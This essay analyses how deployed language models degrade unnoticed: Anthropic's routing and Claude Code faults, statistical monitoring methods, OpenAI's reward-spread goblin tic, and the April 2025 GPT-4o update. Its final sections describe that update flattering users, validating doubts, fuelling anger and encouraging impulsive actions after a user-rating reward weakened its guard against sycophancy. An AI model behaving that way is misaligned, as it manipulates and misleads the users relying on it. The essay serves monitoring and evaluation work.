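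Subgroup testing has to group requests in a way that isolates the fault. In Anthropic's case, short requests were going to servers configured for long ones, so an average over all requests to those servers would have mixed the affected requests with those the servers were meant to receive. Testers would have had to send ordinary short questions directly to each type of server. Other faults may depend on hardware, region, software version or settings. Five such attributes with four values each give 1,024 combinations, and testing them all takes about 92,000 graded requests. Subgroup testing still has an advantage in this example, but a much smaller one.

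### Counting extreme answers

When nobody knows the right subgroup, counting very unusual answers instead of averaging all of them can help. Suppose 1,000 answers have scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises ten of the scores by 4. The average rises by 0.04, which is easy to miss because it is about the size of the standard error. But the number of scores above 3 rises from an expected 1.4 to nearly 10. The average is the better signal if a fault instead raises every score by 0.2, because it rises by more than six standard errors while the expected count above 3 only goes from 1.4 to 2.6.

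So a fixed threshold on single readings works well for a large fault in a few requests, though it works badly for a small shift across all of them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a related problem, in which a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. It measures how surprising each response is under the advertised model, adjusts for settings that shift all responses together, and counts the responses that remain more than 3 standard deviations above expectation.

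When 10% of 200 requests went to the cheaper model, this count raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Two rival tests that compare the responses as a group had no statistical power in the main comparisons after Mei, Tian and colleagues calibrated them for the same range of honest settings. The count's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on the 26 ordinary honest services the researchers tested.

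In long responses, the method almost always missed one version of the substitute when the substitute was an earlier release of the advertised model. The lowest substitution rate tested was 5%, well above 0.8%. The method also requires a copy of the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on Claude.

Anthropic's deployment process now includes a test for unexpected characters, which is a suitable check for the rare-token fault. For the routing fault, counting the short requests that reached long-context servers would have been a more direct check than grading answers. That count should normally be close to zero, so a simple trigger on it might have fired on 5 August.

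### March to April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three product changes. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API that developers use to call the models directly.

| Change | In effect | Affected use | Evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | sessions at the default setting | slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
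| Old reasoning deleted at every turn, through a bug | 26 March to 10 April | sessions resumed after more than an hour | problem not found |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | coding with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | no drop found |

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March. It again had trouble separating them from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

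The lower effort setting was more a misjudgement than a missed detection. Anthropic had measured a small loss before making the change, considered it acceptable in return for shorter waits, and explained the change to users in the product. Many users disagreed that the shorter waits were worth the loss.

The deletion bug was closer to a gradual fault, at least within one session. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. Instead, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude retained less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier decisions and became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests did not catch the error, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. A test set of any size would miss the bug if none of its sessions sat idle for an hour.

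The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task needed more detail, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction in place.

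If the drop was 3 percentage points from a normal rate of 80%, about 1,100 graded answers would be enough to detect it against a known baseline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the original evaluations were too narrow to detect the drop. They may have lacked the kind of task on which the models got worse, in which case more questions of the same kind would not have helped. Anthropic gives no sample size or margin of error, and testing many prompt lines on many evaluations will show some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models declined.

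The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that the staggered changes together felt like one vague, gradual decline. But each change started on a specific day, and none of the three was in effect between 10 and 16 April. Dividing the data by software version and setting would have separated the changes better than fitting a trend line to all complaints.

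The best-known outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before studying it and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, but the timing fits less well. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, she placed the start of the decline at the beginning of the year, about two months before the change in default effort. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that some interface changes had made the model's reasoning less visible without changing how the model worked. A measure based on visible reasoning could therefore fall even if the reasoning itself had not changed.

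### What Anthropic promised to change

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. If the test questions pass through ordinary routing, only 0.8% of them would reach the wrong servers in a repeat of early August, and the bad responses would again barely change the average score. Testing each server group separately would avoid this, but Anthropic does not say which method it uses.

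Most of the 2026 remedies apply before a change reaches everyone. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code and that every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might make answers worse would also get a trial period and a gradual rollout. If a gradual rollout gives 1% of users a bad change, the overall average falls by only a hundredth of the loss in that group, which can hide the fault. Comparing those users with the other 99% on the same day shows the full loss.

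Anthropic also had its automated code reviewer re-examine the changes that introduced the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but a single bug in code already known to be faulty is too little evidence to estimate how often the reviewer would miss other bugs or raise false alarms.

According to both accounts, users helped find the faults, and complaints can be monitored like any other signal. Based on the run lengths for factory charts, a three-sigma chart would take about 44 days to detect a lasting rise of 1 standard deviation in the daily count, and a standard CUSUM chart would take about ten. But complaints are less independent of one another than factory readings, because one popular post can prompt hundreds of others. Complaints also depend on people watching the output, and one user quoted by InfoQ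 pointed out that in automated work a drop in quality may not show until several tasks later.

There appears to be no public test of whether either set of remedies worked. Evaluations missed faults again in 2026, but those faults arose in the product, while the 2025 remedies were mainly for the servers. InfoQ reports one user's claim that the instructions to write less remained after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrases this user quoted differ from the sentence Anthropic published, so they may belong to other instructions. In July, Grush (2026) complained in *I used to love Claude* that Claude increasingly misread his intentions. He had no measurements, and he blamed newer models, which may behave differently by design.

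### What outsiders can detect

An outsider can check whether a model has changed by repeatedly sending it the same questions and comparing the answers. Chauvin and colleagues do this with few requests by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce either token starts to produce only one. Their monitor sends five such prompts three times each. In tests on models they had altered themselves, it detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87.

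They then watched 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests to a different model.

This sensitivity applies to changes that affect every request. With 15 test requests a day and 0.8% of traffic going to the wrong servers, there is an 11% chance that at least one test request is affected. If 16% of traffic is misrouted, the chance is 93%, but one or two odd answers out of 15 would hardly move the average. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit for this harder case that estimates the share of requests that go to another model.

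Outsiders can measure small changes more directly when a service reveals token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services, typically every hour, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, though no provider they contacted confirmed any. Their alarm compares the average log probabilities in two neighbouring windows of 24 readings and requires a difference above 1.0. Because the baseline moves with the readings, a steady drift of slightly less than 1.0 a day would never set off the alarm if there were no noise. They suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement. Anthropic is not among the ten providers they monitored.

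The timing of repeated tests matters too. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days. Each day's two runs used identical prompts, so they served as a null test like Kaplan's. Most answers drifted only slightly over the month, but the study found three larger changes, two of them in Claude. Sonnet 5's answers changed on exactly the six days when it gave August 2026 as its knowledge cutoff instead of January. Testing only on the first and last days would have missed this change.

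Tests run far apart can still find lasting differences. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups with different founders. A year later, a model still available under the same identifier favoured graduates of elite universities about four-fifths as strongly as before. Two measurements can't show whether that change was gradual or sudden. Kaplan cites a similar comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in ChatGPT-5 reversed within two months under the same API name.

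An overall score can hide a change from outsiders too, as it did in Kaplan's preliminary run. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a Claude model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same, even though Anthropic documents the model's identifier as fixed. The weights may well have been identical, since the software that serves them can also alter behaviour.

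None of these findings shows that the answers became worse. A change in political judgements or in the first token of a reply is a reason to run a quality test, which needs graded answers. Outsiders also have to test the product people use, because a monitor connected to Anthropic's API in March and April 2026 would have found none of the three faults in Claude Code.

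## Creature words that spread across ChatGPT versions

The faults in Claude came from specific changes to its software and settings, which engineers could undo. A habit learned in training is harder to remove, because the next model may learn it too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit through several versions of ChatGPT, which increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but OpenAI's figures show why such a rise is easy to dismiss.

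### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI writes that the prevalence did not look especially alarming at the time.

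A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 claimed to see "goblin" in more than half of conversations and quoted the phrase "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI investigated again and found that the creature words were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. OpenAI retired this personality in mid-March.

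GPT-5.5, released in April, still used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), the instruction was never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

OpenAI measured the rise about four months before it retired the personality. Most of that delay occurred because the level seemed too low to matter.

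### A large rise in a rare word

OpenAI does not publish absolute rates, but if 1 response in 10,000 contained "goblin" before GPT-5.1, a 175% rise would bring the rate to 2.75 in 10,000. A trigger set at 1% of responses would not fire until the word became about 36 times as common as that. If each later release brought the same relative rise, the rate would reach 0.57% at the fourth release, counting GPT-5.1 as the first, and would pass the threshold at the fifth.

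A relative threshold, such as a doubling, would fire at the first release. The rise would also be statistically clear, even though the word would still be very rare. In a sample of 100,000 responses, the expected number of mentions rises from 10 to between 27 and 28. If the rate had not changed, only about two in a million such samples would contain 28 or more mentions.

Relative thresholds work badly for even rarer words. If a word normally appears once in 100,000 responses, it will appear three or more times by chance in about 8% of samples of that size. Among 10,000 such words, about 800 would more than double in frequency without any change in the model. A larger sample or a minimum count reduces this problem.

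A real rise can also be harmless, since people presumably ask about goblins more often around Halloween. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. They recommend comparing a model's wording with text written for similar purposes and audiences, because frequency alone is not enough to identify a tic. OpenAI, for example, found in its search that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

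An absolute threshold makes sense if the harm depends on how often users see the word, but it gives late warning of a habit that compounds. In a simplified model of training, suppose each round raises the odds of a mention by 10%. The word then takes about 48 rounds to go from 0.01% to 1% of responses, and about another 48 to reach 50%. A trigger at 1% fires only after half of that time has passed, whereas a trigger at double the starting rate fires after eight rounds.

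### How a reward for one personality spread the words

One of the reward signals in OpenAI's reinforcement learning encouraged the Nerdy personality. OpenAI used Codex to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

A reward with no bias for or against creature words would be expected to favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature words favoured in 16. If there were 21 independent datasets, an unbiased reward would favour creature words in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. The percentage does not measure how large the advantage was. It also does not show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or playful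 answers that happened to contain them, though either would make the words more common.

The company applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. Yet as mentions increased in those training samples, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can spread such a habit further:

1. The reward favours playful responses, and some of these contain creature words.
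2. Training makes the words more common in the model's responses.
3. Developers reuse some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate text.
4. Fine-tuning on the examples makes the words more common still.

OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, so the third step happened. It doesn't report any training runs without the reward or without those examples, so how much each contributed is unknown.

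Independent experiments suggest that such a habit can spread between settings. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models to say "Goblin" under one system prompt and tested them under others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it mostly stayed confined to the prompt used.

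Zhao and colleagues measured how closely a habit was tied to its training prompt by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. In one comparison the gap was 63.5 percentage points, but it was only 4.8 points when the model had first learned the same habit with no system prompt. If creature words had entered ChatGPT's general training data in the same way, later training on a personality could have spread them more easily. But Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by imitation, not by reward, and their models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters.

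### Two-thirds of the mentions in 2.5% of responses

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. The ratio between the two rates of mentions per response is

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

Responses from the Nerdy personality therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. Averaging over all traffic made the problem look smaller, as it had with Claude's routing fault.

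The same shares give a rough upper limit on how often the word appeared. If Nerdy responses averaged at most one "goblin" each, ChatGPT as a whole averaged at most 3.7 per 100 responses, and responses outside Nerdy averaged at most 1.3 per 100.

PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives OpenAI's figures for how mentions changed in each personality from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. They rose by 3,881% in Nerdy, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in Default, and fell in Efficient and Professional. A trigger set at a doubling of mentions would have fired for Nerdy, Quirky and Friendly but not for Default.

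These figures do not fit well with OpenAI's finding that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two comparisons differ, since one follows samples during training and the other compares two finished models in use. The instructions for a personality such as Efficient may also have discouraged metaphors in general. Still, the figures leave some doubt about how much of the change outside Nerdy came from the Nerdy reward.

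Small tests could easily miss the habit. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an informal experiment published shortly before OpenAI's explanation, the writer asked five GPT models ten times each what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. With no system prompt, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. But even at a rate of 1.3 mentions per 100 responses, a set of ten responses would contain no mentions about 88% of the time.

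Another of the writer's prompts asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never, whereas in ordinary use the later versions used the word more often. The writer took these results as evidence that the habit was not a training artefact, but OpenAI then reported that it was.

### Why GPT-5.5 still showed a rise

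Retiring the Nerdy personality stopped people from using its prompt, but did not remove creature words from training examples or undo what a model had already learned. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

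When a habit passes from one model to the next, developers need an alarm before the next training run to keep the habit out of it. An alarm in November might have helped with GPT-5.5, though OpenAI does not say when that model's training began.

Retiring the Nerdy personality also made the overall rate misleading. If former Nerdy users' conversations became like everyone else's, the average number of mentions would have fallen to about 34% of its old level even if the model hadn't changed. The rate outside Nerdy could then almost triple before the overall average returned to its old level. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 under the same personality avoids this problem.

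### Comparing each release only with the last

A developer might block a release if some unwanted behaviour is more than twice as common as in the previous one. OpenAI does not say that it used such a rule for creature words, so this is an inference about how a similar habit could get through. Suppose "goblin" starts at 1 mention per 10,000 responses and every release raises it by 64%, the figure for the Default personality:

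| Release | Mentions per 10,000 responses | Rise since previous release | Rise since first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | | |
| 2 | 1.6 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 64% | 169% |
| 4 | 4.4 | 64% | 341% |
| 5 | 7.2 | 64% | 623% |
| 6 | 11.9 | 64% | 1,086% |

The rule never blocks a release, although the word becomes nearly 12 times as common, because it compares each release only with the previous one, so its baseline rises along with the word's frequency. A threshold at 1% of responses, or 100 in 10,000, would not fire within these six releases either. A rule that compares every release with the first would block the third.

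The actual case was less gradual than this example. The 175% rise after GPT-5.1 would have triggered the doubling rule if anyone had been counting the word before launch. The rise in the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would also have triggered it if OpenAI had tested that personality separately. Comparing only with the last release is a plausible weakness in general, but OpenAI's figures do not show that it caused the delay here.

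Comparing every release with the first one also picks up the style changes developers made on purpose, which add up over time. A developer could instead compare each candidate release with both the previous release and one from a year earlier, and update the older reference only after someone has reviewed the differences.

### A sudden change that also passed review

A much more serious behavioural fault had appeared a year earlier, and it developed quickly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

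The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users. Both sets of results looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. Although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

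The fault was already present in the version the reviewers tested, so slowness can't explain this failure. A lower threshold or a CUSUM would not have helped either, since neither can act on a quantity that nobody records. The A/B test results may even have moved in the wrong direction, much as stability did in Şenol's conversations. Wu and colleagues describe experiments with 2,405 participants, in which validating advice made people less willing to repair conflicts, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

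OpenAI recognised the problem within days of the update's general release. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, and began rolling back the update the next day. It then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good.

### Looking for habits that nobody has listed

A sycophancy evaluation would not have counted how often GPT-5.1 used the word "goblin". Tests added after one fault can catch that fault if it recurs, but a new habit may need a different measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a pilot check that used de-identified conversations, broadly representative of real traffic, to estimate the rates of safety-relevant behaviours before release. Such a check is more realistic than a fixed set of test questions, but someone still has to specify which behaviours to measure.

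Developers can look for verbal tics without choosing words in advance by comparing how often two releases use each word in their vocabulary on the same prompts. With 50,000 words and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per word, the comparison would flag about five words per release by chance, few enough for a person to inspect. Because both releases' counts vary by chance, the comparison would usually miss the rise in "goblin" from the earlier example with 100,000 responses from each release, but would normally flag it with 400,000 from each. Splitting the comparison by personality would require more responses but would show which personalities used each word most.

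A word count would probably not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because a model can endorse a bad plan in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues point out that an evaluator can judge sycophancy only by comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.
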